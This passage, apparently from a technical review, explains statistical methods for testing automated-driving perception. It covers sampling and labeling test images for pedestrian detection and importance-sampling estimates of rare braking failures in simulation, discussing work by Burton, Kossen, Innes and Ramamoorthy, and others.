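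Even scenario-based testing, which Betschinske and colleagues expect to shape the field, cannot fully replace road testing, because it needs data from real roads to show that the scenarios cover what cars encounter. They suggest combining methods, for example by replaying recordings from high-yield routes and counting false collision predictions. Apart from a few distance calculations, however, they found hardly any published examples of such an argument carried out in detail for a specific system.

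## Pedestrian detection: choosing which images to label and test

To split a safety target into how often a car encounters pedestrians and how often its network misses them, developers need to measure the miss rate. A camera that takes twenty images a second produces 72,000 an hour, but people have to label them by hand, so developers label only a small part of what they record. The value of a test result depends largely on how they choose that part.

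### The claim and its evidence

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, worked through the case of a pedestrian-recognition network at the supplier Bosch and the University of York. They write the safety claim as a contract. The developer states assumptions about the input, for example that street furniture or baby strollers may hide part of a pedestrian, and gives guarantees about the output. The network has to recognize pedestrians of a certain size in pixels, even when something hides a certain percentage of the body. Misses and false detections have to stay below set percentages, and each box has to lie within a set number of pixels of the true position. (The paper leaves all these values as letters.) The claim is then

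P(guarantees hold | assumptions hold) > required performance

Nobody can measure this probability over all possible images, so the developer measures something else, such as the proportion of test images the network gets right, and argues that a good enough result implies the claim. Burton and colleagues test that inference with four questions, which they answer for two kinds of evidence.

| Question | Results on a set of test images | Analysis of robustness to small changes in an image |
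|---|---|---|
| Can it reveal the relevant faults? | It measures overall performance, but a systematic weakness may stay hidden | Only faults that appear under the kinds of change the tester has specified |
| Is the sample representative? | It probably shares the biases of the training data, and rare critical cases may be absent | The search around each starting image is exhaustive, but the result depends on which images the tester starts from |
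| Does the measurement bear on the required performance? | Yes, if the test images match the conditions of use | Unclear |
| Do the results extend to other images? | Only as far as the size and mixture of the set allow | No clear method exists |

A developer can also offer evidence about how the network was trained, or about safeguards during driving such as a run-time monitor. This evidence makes the claim more plausible but does not quantify the misses. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, have since developed the York approach into a six-stage process called AMLAS. It runs from the whole vehicle's safety requirements to the network's deployment, and one stage sets requirements for the training and test data.

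### Covering the legs

Burton and colleagues next looked for evidence against their claim, focusing on partly hidden pedestrians. Each layer of a neural network produces many grids of numbers, called feature maps, which respond to different patterns in the image. The researchers trained a small network on CityPersons, a collection of street images with labeled pedestrians, and searched for feature maps that respond to the lower half of the body. They counted a map as active if its average value in the lower half of a pedestrian's box was higher than its average over the whole image. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images from Munich. The ten maps they list were active in 80 to 85% of cases when the legs were visible and in 5 to 25% when the mask covered them.

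This result is counter-evidence because it weakens the argument that a network copes with occlusion if it scores well on a test set that includes partly hidden people. If the network relies heavily on legs, its score depends on which half of the body is hidden. It could score well on a set full of people under umbrellas and still fail when a parked car hides somebody from the waist down.

The experiment does not show that the network missed any pedestrians. The researchers chose these maps because they respond to legs, so a weaker response when the legs are masked is unsurprising, and other maps may respond well enough to heads and shoulders. Comparing the number of misses with and without the mask would have shown whether covering the legs causes the network to miss people, but the paper does not report those numbers. The maps give testers a good reason to add images with covered legs, but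 they do not provide an estimate of the risk.

### Coverage and the operational profile

The images a test set needs depend on its purpose. It must cover every listed condition if the aim is to find out whether the network works in all of them. Estimating how often the network fails in use instead requires images that match the operational profile, meaning how often each condition occurs in use.

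Suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and 2% of all encounters with pedestrians happen at night. Its overall miss rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%

A test set with equal numbers of day and night encounters gives an unweighted miss rate of 5.5%, nearly five times too high. The set still works for comparing day with night, but to get the overall rate, the tester has to weight each condition's miss rate by that condition's share of real encounters, as in the formula above. Dividing the recordings into groups, sampling from each group and weighting the results is called stratified sampling.

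The choice of images also affects the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. With 2,000 labeled encounters, the example works out as follows.

| How the tester chooses 2,000 encounters | At night | Standard error of the night rate (percentage points) | Standard error of the overall rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the operational profile | about 40 | 4.7 | 0.24 |
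| Half day, half night, then reweighted | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| In the proportion that is best for the overall rate | 116 | 2.8 | 0.23 |

The half-and-half set gives a much better estimate of the night rate but a worse one of the overall rate, because half the labels go to the 2% of encounters that happen at night. Even the best split between day and night saves only about 8% of the labels compared with a random draw, since the network finds most pedestrians in both.

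Stratification reduces labeling more when the groups separate likely errors from likely successes. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped images by the network's predicted performance on them. In their experiments on computer vision datasets, this made accuracy estimates up to ten times as efficient as those from simple random sampling. They also found that including the predictions for unlabeled images in the estimate generally helped.

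The weights are an assumption about traffic. If 4% of encounters happen at night instead of 2%, the overall miss rate in the example is 1.36%. Weighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the set.

Developers often choose images to cover a range of driving conditions. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) labeled 30 images from each of 25 driving scenarios, six from each of five cameras. The images were spaced out in time, and those with at least one vehicle or pedestrian were preferred. A set like this works well for comparing detectors across conditions. However, average performance over its 750 images would match performance on the road only if the 25 scenarios were equally common there. The preference for images with vehicles or pedestrians also leaves fewer empty scenes for finding false detections.

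### Covering pairs of conditions

When more than a few conditions vary, even one image of every combination is too many. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020) describe a child crossing the road in front of a car at an intersection. Ten properties can vary, including time of day, fog, rain, the state of the road surface and the contrast between the person and the background. After they remove combinations they treat as impossible, such as a wet road without reflections, 9,216 remain.

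The remedy, which comes from software testing, is to cover every pair of values at least once. Fog has to appear with each time of day and each road surface, but not with every combination of the two. One image covers many pairs, so 21 test cases are enough for all 321 pairs. Covering all combinations of three values takes 73 cases, and all combinations of four takes 210.

Random selection covers pairs less efficiently. In a simulation by Gladisch and colleagues, 21 randomly chosen cases missed about 28 pairs and 50 cases missed about three, while 100 cases usually covered them all. The method can also reveal gaps in existing data. The researchers checked which of 34 kinds of object appeared together in Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images. Its validation images covered 82.9% of the possible pairs, counting both presence and absence, and none contained a tunnel. A developer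 can fill such gaps with new recordings or synthetic images, as Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose.

Testing pairs works well for conventional software because one or two factors cause most of its faults, but it is less clear whether this holds for neural networks. *TestifAI* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. On five vision and language benchmarks, its method used the results of tests with two simultaneous disturbances to predict the results of tests with three or four, with an aggregate error below 7%. Even with a low aggregate error, the prediction for a particular dangerous combination could still be badly wrong.

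One image per combination is also too few for a network that fails only some of the time. If the network misses 10% of pedestrians in fog at dusk, it has a 90% chance of detecting the pedestrian in a single such image. A tester would need 22 independent images for a 90% chance of seeing at least one miss.

### Labeling where errors are likely

Active testing chooses images one at a time, using the labels obtained so far. In *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021), a second model, the surrogate, estimates how wrong the network is likely to be on each unlabeled image. The tester then draws the next image at random, giving images with larger estimated errors a higher chance. After someone labels the image, the tester records the network's actual error and can update the surrogate with the new label before the next draw.

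The selected images are harder than average, so their plain average would make the network look worse than it is. Kossen and colleagues correct for this by weighting each error, a form of importance sampling:

**weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]**

Here N is the number of images in the pool, M is the number the tester will label, m is this image's position in the labeling order, and q is its probability of being selected in that draw. Suppose the tester labels 100 images out of 10,000. If the first image was five times as likely to be selected as in a uniform draw, its weight is 0.21, so its error counts about a fifth as much as it would in a uniform draw. If it was half as likely to be selected as in a uniform draw, its error counts about twice as much.

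Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection for the same precision on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, two datasets of small images, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. The reduction depends on the surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues trained a network on only 250 images of clothing and used its own uncertainty to choose the test images, the result was worse than with random selection. A simple surrogate of a different type did best in that experiment because it made different mistakes from the network.

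Overconfidence matters even more in pedestrian detection, where a network may miss someone without its output showing any uncertainty. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a missed pedestrian, and the surrogate gives each of them a tenth of the average chance of selection. If the tester labels 200 images, about four runs in five will include none of the 100, so the estimate will omit these misses, which occur in 1% of images. In the remaining runs, each one selected raises the estimate by about five percentage points. The method is correct on average over many runs, but a developer usually does only one. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum chance of selection for every image, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

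Detection is also harder than classifying whole images because one image may contain many objects. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *MetaAT* that earlier methods, which used several networks as the surrogate, fell short on tasks such as object detection and segmentation (assigning every pixel to a kind of object). On Cityscapes, they estimated a network's performance with an error of 1.36% using 0.07% of the annotations, which they describe as a tenfold improvement. The 1.36% error is for average performance and does not show how well the method would measure rare misses.

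In *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) compare sets of images by the objects in them, which helps a developer choose a representative validation set without first training a detector. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) adds a running estimate of how accurate the test result is. This would be useful for detectors too, because a tester otherwise can't tell a good surrogate from an overconfident one.

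### How much a clip is worth

All the standard errors above assume independent encounters, but the results for successive images in a video are correlated. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with the effective sample size:

**effective number = n / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]**

Here n is the total number of images, k is the number per clip, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two images from the same clip. It is 1 if the network always gets either all or none of a clip's images right, and 0 if the results are unrelated. For 100,000 images in 1,000 clips of 100, with a correlation of 0.5:

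100,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 100,000 / 50.5 ≈ 1,980

The 100,000 images therefore give about as much information about the miss rate as 1,980 independent ones. At a miss rate of 1.18%, the standard error is 0.24 percentage points. Treating the images as independent would understate it as 0.03 percentage points.

Labeling ten images from each clip would give an effective number of 1,818 independent images, which is 92% of the information for a tenth of the labeling. The effective number from these 1,000 clips cannot exceed 2,000, however many images each contains. The same 10,000 labels spread over 5,000 clips, two from each, would be equivalent to about 6,700 independent images. Spacing images out in time, as in the adverse-weather test set, lowers the correlation, but images from the same drive still have the same weather and street in common. Even at a correlation of 0.1 within each scenario,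 750 images, with 30 from each scenario, would be equivalent to about 190 independent images.

Developers have to estimate the correlation between images in a clip from data, and it probably varies between conditions. Different clips may also resemble each other if the cars keep passing the same junction. Because of these similarities, developers should assign whole clips, or preferably whole places, to either training or testing. If neighboring images from one clip end up in both, the network is tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on.

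### Wrong labels and harmless misses

A tester counts a miss when the network fails to detect a labeled pedestrian, but the label is sometimes wrong. Suppose 0.5% of the boxes marked "pedestrian" contain something else, such as a figure on a poster, and the network correctly ignores them. A true miss rate of 1.18% then appears as about 1.67%. Missing labels are more dangerous because they hide real misses. If the people who label the images also overlook 30% of the pedestrians whom the network misses, perhaps because of the same dark coats, the measured rate falls from 1.18% to about 0.83%.

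Adding more images does not remove either error, and the labels matter more as the miss rate falls. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes tests in which a separate reference system observes the same scene as the car. This helps if the reference system has better sensors or a better view than the car, but a pedestrian behind a van may be invisible to both.

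Even with perfect labels, an average miss rate counts every miss equally. In a set of 10,000 labeled pedestrians, 200 might be in the car's path and close enough to require braking. If network A misses 100 pedestrians, including one of the 200, and network B misses 60, including ten of the 200, then B has the better average but is ten times as likely to miss someone the car might hit. A test for a safety case should therefore report misses by distance and position, and count how often the network loses a pedestrian for long enough to delay braking. Dividing the results this way again leaves fewer cases to count. With 200 relevant pedestrians and no misses, a tester can claim only that the miss rate is below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

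A detector can also perform poorly on groups of images that nobody thought to test separately. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* presents a method in which general-purpose AI models describe each image, for instance by a person's clothing or the lighting, and an algorithm looks for combinations of these features with unusually many errors. The method includes a correction for mistakes in the descriptions. A tester who examines many groups will find some that look bad by chance, so each group the search identifies needs checking on new images.

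### When to stop testing

A developer eventually has to stop testing, and Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing has no satisfactory rule for deciding when. A tester could stop at full coverage, but what counts as full depends on how the tester divides up the conditions. Dividing distance to the pedestrian into three bands gives fewer combinations to test than dividing it into ten, and the number of bands is largely arbitrary.

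They propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, which is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile:

**probability of failure = Σ (share of scenario type i in use) × (failure probability within type i)**

The day-and-night calculation was this sum with two types. Full coverage does not give either factor in the sum, so the remaining risk is unknown. Suppose a network passes all 21 pairwise test cases for the child at the intersection. If those cases were a random sample of real traffic, 21 passes would show with 95% confidence only that the probability of failure is below about 13%. Because testers chose the cases for coverage, the passes do not support even that bound.

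With this measure, the risk that the assessor will accept determines when testing can stop. To show that the probability of failure is at most one in 10,000, testers need to run about 30,000 random scenarios without a failure. They can also estimate the probability from scenarios chosen by type, as long as they know how common each type is and correct for how they selected the cases within it. Zhao and colleagues concede that the profile is difficult to estimate, particularly because new roads and roadworks keep changing it.

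Testing also helps developers find and repair faults. Zhao and colleagues compare scenario-based testing with road miles for this purpose, treating road miles as random scenarios. In their simplest model, the system has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of random scenarios. If testing reveals the fault, the developer removes it completely. After t random scenarios, the expected probability of failure is q × (1 − q)^t.

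If the fault can appear in any type of scenario, scenario-based testing is better whenever its test cases have a higher chance than q of revealing the fault. If the fault is confined to one type, the better method depends on how common that type is. For example, a fault might have a q of one in 10,000, with a budget of 10,000 tests divided equally among 100 types of scenario.

| Share of real traffic made up by the type with the fault | Chance that random testing misses the fault | Chance that scenario-based testing misses it |
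|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 20% | 37% | 95% |

In the first row, random testing gives the rare type only about 10 tests, while scenario-based testing gives it 100. In the second row, random testing gives the common type about 2,000 tests and scenario-based testing still gives it 100, spending the rest on types without the fault. (Zhao and colleagues end their version of the second case by writing that scenario-based testing leaves the lower probability of failure, but their derivation gives the opposite.)

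A developer doesn't know in advance which row applies, and this is a reason to spend part of the budget on each method. The assumption of a perfect repair is also doubtful, since retraining a neural network may introduce new errors elsewhere. After retraining on the failed images, the network will probably do better on them than on the road, so a new estimate of the miss rate requires newly labeled images.

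## A braking system in simulation: sampling rare perception failures

Random scenarios are much cheaper to run in a simulator than on the road, because a computer can run many at once and nobody gets hurt in a crash. Rare failures still take a very large number of runs. Suppose a tester simulates N random drives and divides the number of crashes by N to estimate the crash probability p. The typical error, as a fraction of p, is about

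1 / √(N × p)

Since N × p is the expected number of crashes, the relative error depends only on how many crashes the tester sees. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 crashes. If the brakes fail in one drive in a million, that means 100 million drives, and reducing the error to 1% would take 10 billion.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, used the open-source driving simulator CARLA to test an emergency brake that relies on a neural network to find obstacles in camera images. They estimated a crash probability of roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, using about a thousand drives per estimate, each lasting five simulated seconds. Running 100 million such drives would have meant simulating almost 16 years of driving. They managed with so few by making missed obstacles more common than they really are and correcting for this afterwards, and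 by replacing the neural network with a statistical model of its errors. The correction has a firm mathematical basis, but the replacement has to be taken more on trust.

### Weighting the drives back

The correction is importance sampling, which the steel-bridge example used for test routes. Let x stand for everything that varies at random in a drive, such as the light and the speed of the car in front. Let p(x) be the probability of that drive in real traffic and q(x) the probability with which the tester selects it. I(x) is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability μ is then

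μ = Σ I(x) × p(x) = Σ I(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

The second form only multiplies and divides by q(x), but it turns the sum into an average over drives selected by q. The tester can therefore estimate it from N such drives:

**estimate = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)**

The ratio p/q is the weight of a drive. The derivation fails if q(x) is zero for any drive that can happen and can end in a crash, because the sum then leaves that drive out.

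Suppose glare occurs in one of 1,000 drives and makes the brake fail in one of 100 of those, so the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵. A tester who simulates 1,000 drives, all with glare, will see about ten failures. Each failure has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 10/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling would need about a million drives to produce ten failures. The thousandfold reduction comes from knowing that glare is dangerous and that it occurs in one of 1,000 drives. If glare actually occurs in one of 500, the estimate is half the true probability.

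Suppose the brake also fails in one of every 50,000 drives without glare, perhaps because of reflections on wet roads. The true probability is then about 3 × 10⁻⁵, but the glare-only test still gives 10⁻⁵, and more runs would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

Drawing half the runs from ordinary traffic is an obvious precaution. It makes the estimator unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, but a single test can still miss important failures, as active testing can with an overconfident surrogate. In a test of 1,000 runs, the roughly 500 ordinary drives have only a 1% chance of including a failure without glare, so 99 out of 100 testers would still report an estimate of about 10⁻⁵.

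### Learning where to sample

In the glare example, the tester already knew which conditions to sample. The best possible q would contain only drives that end in a crash, in the same proportions as in real traffic. Every weight would then equal μ, the number the tester wants to find, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this q directly, because doing so requires knowing μ.

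The cross-entropy method, introduced by Reuven Rubinstein, searches for a good sampling distribution in rounds. The tester starts with a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as the average gap between two cars, and runs a batch of drives. The tester ranks the drives by how close they came to a crash and keeps the most dangerous few percent, then chooses new parameters that make these drives, weighted by p/q, as probable as possible, and runs another batch. In the first round, the most dangerous drives may be ones in which the gap fell below eight meters. The next batch is drawn from a distribution fitted to those drives, so its most dangerous drives may come within four meters, and after several rounds they include crashes. The tester then uses runs from the final distribution to estimate the crash probability.

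An early application to automated cars was *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, by Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016). (This is not the Zhao cited above on scenario-based testing.) They took 403,581 lane changes from recordings of ordinary driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and used those in which the following car was closing in. They described each by the speed of the car changing lanes, the gap behind it, and the time to collision. The car under test was a set of equations, with no neural network, that represented cruise control and an emergency brake modeled on that of a 2011 Volvo.

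For conflicts, which Zhao and colleagues defined by distance, the search made small gaps more common and left the time to collision almost unchanged. For crashes, it made short times to collision more common and left the gaps almost unchanged, because the brake reacts to the time to collision.

The reported savings in distance driven ranged from 2,000 to 20,000 times. For conflicts, however, importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes only from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the savings came from not simulating the driving between lane changes. A driver covers 7.64 miles on average per lane change of this kind, while the simulation covers only the few seconds of the maneuver. Any simulation of separate scenarios saves those miles, with or without importance sampling, provided nothing dangerous happens on them.

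### Five hundred random quantities

A realistic simulation has far more than three random quantities, which can make the weights very uneven. The weight of a drive is the product of one ratio for each quantity, so small changes multiply. Suppose each quantity follows a normal distribution and the tester shifts every average by a fifth of a standard deviation. With ten quantities, 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 670 equally weighted ones, but with 500 quantities, it takes nearly 500 million runs to get the equivalent of one. A few runs with enormous weights dominate the estimate, and a sample of ordinary size will probably contain none of them.

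O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues faced this problem with about 500 random quantities in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They simulated a whole driving system, including its neural networks, among five other vehicles on a two-kilometer stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The random quantities included the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and 404 parameters of the neural network that imitated human drivers. To keep the sampling weights stable, they restricted the search severely. For example, it could shift the average of each of the 404 parameters by at most 0.01.

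The restricted search produced two to 20 times as many dangerous events per run as plain sampling. With gains this small, the number of runs used by the search itself matters. In one experiment, 100,000 weighted runs put the probability of a very close approach at 19.8 per million, with a standard error of 8.9. Plain sampling would have needed between 160,000 and 250,000 runs for the same precision, depending on the true probability, but the search had already used 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. For a second system, which drove by rendered camera images, O'Kelly and colleagues used a much shorter search of 20,000 runs. The method then needed 70,000 runs in total, compared with at least 177,000 for plain sampling of the rarest event.

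In the paper's tables, importance sampling gave a lower probability than the largest plain sample for the same system in seven of the eight possible comparisons. In two of these seven, the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. We would expect this pattern if the search had missed some of the ways to crash, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the eight events overlap.

### A statistical stand-in for the detector

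O'Kelly and colleagues gave their networks rendered images. Innes and Ramamoorthy wanted to avoid this because a detector may make different mistakes on rendered images than on real ones, and rendering makes a simulation need about ten times as much computation. They argue that the simulator doesn't need realistic images as long as the simulated detector is right and wrong in the same situations as the real one. For the simulated detector, they use a perception error model, which takes a short description of the scene and outputs the probability that the detector finds the object.

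They fitted the model as follows:

- They trained YOLO-v3, a widely used object detector, on KITTI, a collection of real street images with labeled road users.
- They paired each labeled obstacle with the closest box from the detector, and so obtained a record of which obstacles it had found.
- They described each obstacle with 14 numbers, which covered its type, its position and rotation, and whether something hid it partly or mostly. This left 37,498 obstacles with complete descriptions.
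- They trained a small neural network to predict from the 14 numbers whether the detector had found the obstacle.

During a simulated drive, the simulator works out the same numbers for the car in front. If the error model gives a 98% chance of detection, the braking system receives a detection with that probability and otherwise receives nothing.

The fit was moderate. Given one obstacle that the detector found and one that it missed, the model assigned the higher detection probability to the found obstacle in 77.7% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This score measures only how well the model ranks obstacles. The crash probability depends on the actual values of the detection probabilities, so the model must also be well calibrated, meaning that the detector finds 98% of the obstacles to which the model gives a 98% chance of detection. Innes and Ramamoorthy state calibration as a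 core assumption. They don't say whether the detector was trained on the same images from which they took its errors. If it was, the model would probably overestimate how well the detector works on new images.

### Sampling misses image by image

In the test scenario, the car follows 15 meters behind another at 70 kilometers per hour until the front car stops abruptly. The software receives 20 detection results per second and applies the emergency brake when the detector reports an obstacle within ten meters. A run counts as a crash if the windscreen camera comes within two meters of the car in front.

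As with the pedestrian in the road, only a long series of misses is dangerous. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that finds the obstacle in 99% of images and causes a crash only if it misses the obstacle for a full second, or 20 images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low for a tester ever to see it by plain sampling.

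The simplest way to get more crashes is to ignore the error model and decide every detection by coin toss, but this makes the weights far too small. If the true chance of a miss is 1%, each simulated miss multiplies the weight by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each detection multiplies it by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Suppose 80 of a drive's 100 images come at times when a miss would do no harm. The coin will produce about 40 misses among them, and these 80 images alone will multiply the weight by about 10⁻⁵⁶. The simulated crashes come with so many harmless misses that practically none of them could happen on the road.

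Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore let the detection probability depend on the state of the drive, here the distance to the car in front. A second small neural network sets this probability, and the cross-entropy method adjusts it over ten rounds of 100 runs. After training, it left detections at large distances almost as the error model has them, between 98% and 99.9%, so those images hardly affect the weight. As the car came close enough for a missed obstacle to cause a crash, it gradually lowered the probability. (Even so, the weights differed so much during training that less likely runs had practically no influence. The researchers raised each weight to the power 0.1, which turns a ratio of 10²⁰ into one of 100. They did this only for training, and the final estimate uses the full weights.)

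| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 10,000 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss, 100 runs | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Coin toss, 1,000 runs | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Distance-dependent sampling, 100 runs | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The probabilities are averages over ten repetitions. The coin toss gave the most crashes but by far the worst estimate, so a high share of crashes does not show that a sampling method is good. Its 100-run estimate was 33 orders of magnitude below the distance-dependent result, yet had a standard error of only 18% of its value. The standard error is calculated only from the sampled runs, which did not include the likelier kinds of crash. Using ten times as many runs raised the estimate about 18,000-fold, which reveals the problem more clearly than the standard error does.

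The distance-dependent estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or 76% of its value, but its order of magnitude is probably right for the simulated system. Innes and Ramamoorthy repeated the experiment with two other ways of ranking runs by danger, one of which gave more weight to cars that stayed close for a long time, and got 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵. They could not check any of the three estimates against plain sampling, which would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs for an error of 10%, so they relied on two indirect signs, the share of runs that crashed and how probable the crashes were under the error model. All three versions share an error model and a kind of search, so their agreement doesn't rule out a way of crashing that they all missed.

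### What the error model leaves out

A probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ means one crash in 200 trillion emergency stops. That figure may be correct for the simulated brake, but it is not credible for a real car.

The main reason is that the error model treats misses in successive images as independent given the 14 numbers. These numbers don't include the time of day, the weather or reflections from the road, all of which Innes and Ramamoorthy name as likely influences on a real detector. Such conditions last much longer than a twentieth of a second. Suppose that in one drive out of 10,000 the sun is so low that the detector misses the car in front in 90% of images, while in all other drives it misses the car in 1%. The overall miss rate is then 1.009% instead of 1%, a difference that hardly any test on single images would detect. But in the drive with low sun, the probability of 20 misses in a row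 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Over all drives it is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, whereas an error model that leaves out the sun would give about 10⁻⁴⁰. Omitting one variable can therefore make the estimate too low by 35 orders of magnitude, even if the model's average miss rate is almost exactly right.

Small calibration errors also multiply. The typical crash in the experiment was about as improbable as nine misses in a row, each with a 1% chance. If the true chance of a miss at close range were 2%, nine in a row would be 512 times as likely.

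More simulated runs can't correct either error, because they all use the same error model. A developer could instead take videos in which the detector missed something and compare how long the runs of consecutive misses last with those the error model produces. If the real ones last longer, the model is missing some lasting condition. The developer can then label that condition and let it vary at random from drive to drive, like the glare in the earlier example. Importance sampling would work well here, but the result would depend mostly on how common the condition is, which has to be learned from real traffic and weather, not the simulator. Innes and Ramamoorthy expect a company to employ teams of annotators to record such conditions for each image.

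Their model also can't produce false detections, because they built it from labeled obstacles that the detector either found or missed. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about false braking. They consider this limitation common in such models and think a more expressive model could overcome it.

The method is still useful despite these objections. Engineers can use it to find the distances at which misses matter most, and to compare two versions of the braking software under the same assumed errors. For a safety case, the most reasonable reading of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is that crashes will have causes other than independent misses by this detector. The evidence should therefore focus on conditions that make the detector fail for a second or more.

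### Larger problems and larger savings

Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) also tried to apply importance sampling to systems with many random quantities, in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*. They first train a neural network to predict which inputs will cause a failure. They then look for the most probable input in each region of predicted failures and sample around all of these points. This addresses systems that can fail in several unrelated ways, where a search with a single center would probably find only one of them.

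The reduction in runs depended strongly on the problem. For a car between a vehicle cutting in and another following closely behind, the method needed 178,832 runs instead of 431,210, a factor of 2.4. For a network classifying traffic signs under artificial image noise, it needed 43 times fewer runs, and up to 659 times fewer when the noise was weaker and errors were rarer. The 659 figure relies on a calculated number of runs for plain sampling, which would have taken too long to run. Arief and colleagues also stopped the search for probable failures among the signs after 72 hours and 100 points, though they believed there were many more.

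They warn that a rare-event test can easily underestimate the failure rate with no visible sign of trouble. A version of their method guards against this by estimating an upper bound, which holds if the shape of the failure region meets certain conditions. This version needed even fewer runs, but its result was five times too high for the driving scenario and 14 times too high for the signs. Such a bound could support a claim that a system is safe enough if the system has a large margin, but it is little help in choosing between two systems of similar quality.

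*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported the largest savings. Neural networks control the vehicles around the car under test. These vehicles mostly drive normally but at selected moments make a dangerous maneuver, such as cutting in. The method then weights the results to reflect how often such maneuvers occur in normal traffic. The networks are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because nearly all the driving data is uneventful, so Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and joined up the critical moments. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a moment the training keeps.

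Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated vehicles around it, and found that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Using a real car makes this more convincing than a purely simulated result, but the surrounding traffic still came from a model of human drivers. They describe their acceleration as "without loss of unbiasedness", which means that the weighted results agree on average with the same test under that model's normal traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than the modeled ones, the estimated crash rate will be wrong by a corresponding amount.

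| Work | What varies at random | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2016 | Three properties of a lane change | 2,000 to 20,000 times fewer miles (16 times fewer runs for conflicts) |
| O'Kelly and colleagues, 2018 | About 500 properties of surrounding traffic | 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events per run |
| Arief and colleagues, 2022 | Positions and speeds of two other cars, or noise in an image | 2.4 times fewer runs for driving, 43 to 659 times fewer for signs |
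| Feng and colleagues, 2023 | Maneuvers of surrounding vehicles | 1,000 to 100,000 times faster evaluation |

These factors aren't comparable, because some are based on miles and others on runs. The savings also generally grow as the event becomes rarer, so a factor of 20,000 may reflect a safe car as much as a good method.

More recent work has focused on making the estimates dependable. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of sampling distributions, and gives accurate results in its numerical examples for probabilities between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵. If each run is quick, plain sampling can check answers in that range, but not at 10⁻¹⁵. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee, for a limited number of runs, on how far off the estimate may be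 and how likely the random sample is to keep it within that limit.

An alternative is subset simulation, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes as splitting one rare event into a product of more frequent ones. A probability of one in a million might be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, such as the gap falling below eight meters, then below six given that it has fallen below eight. If all runs were independent, about 32,000 would be enough for an error of 10%, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. In practice they are not independent, because the runs for each later step are altered copies of runs from the step before. Innes and Ramamoorthy accept that this approach copes better with long sequences but consider it impractical for slow simulators, because each step needs so many copies.

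### Finding failures without measuring their rate

Many tests in simulation aim only to find some drive in which the system fails. Engineers call this falsification or adversarial search. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) covers 32 papers on testing in realistic simulators. Most of the papers look for a first failure, more failures or more severe ones, and only a few estimate a failure rate.

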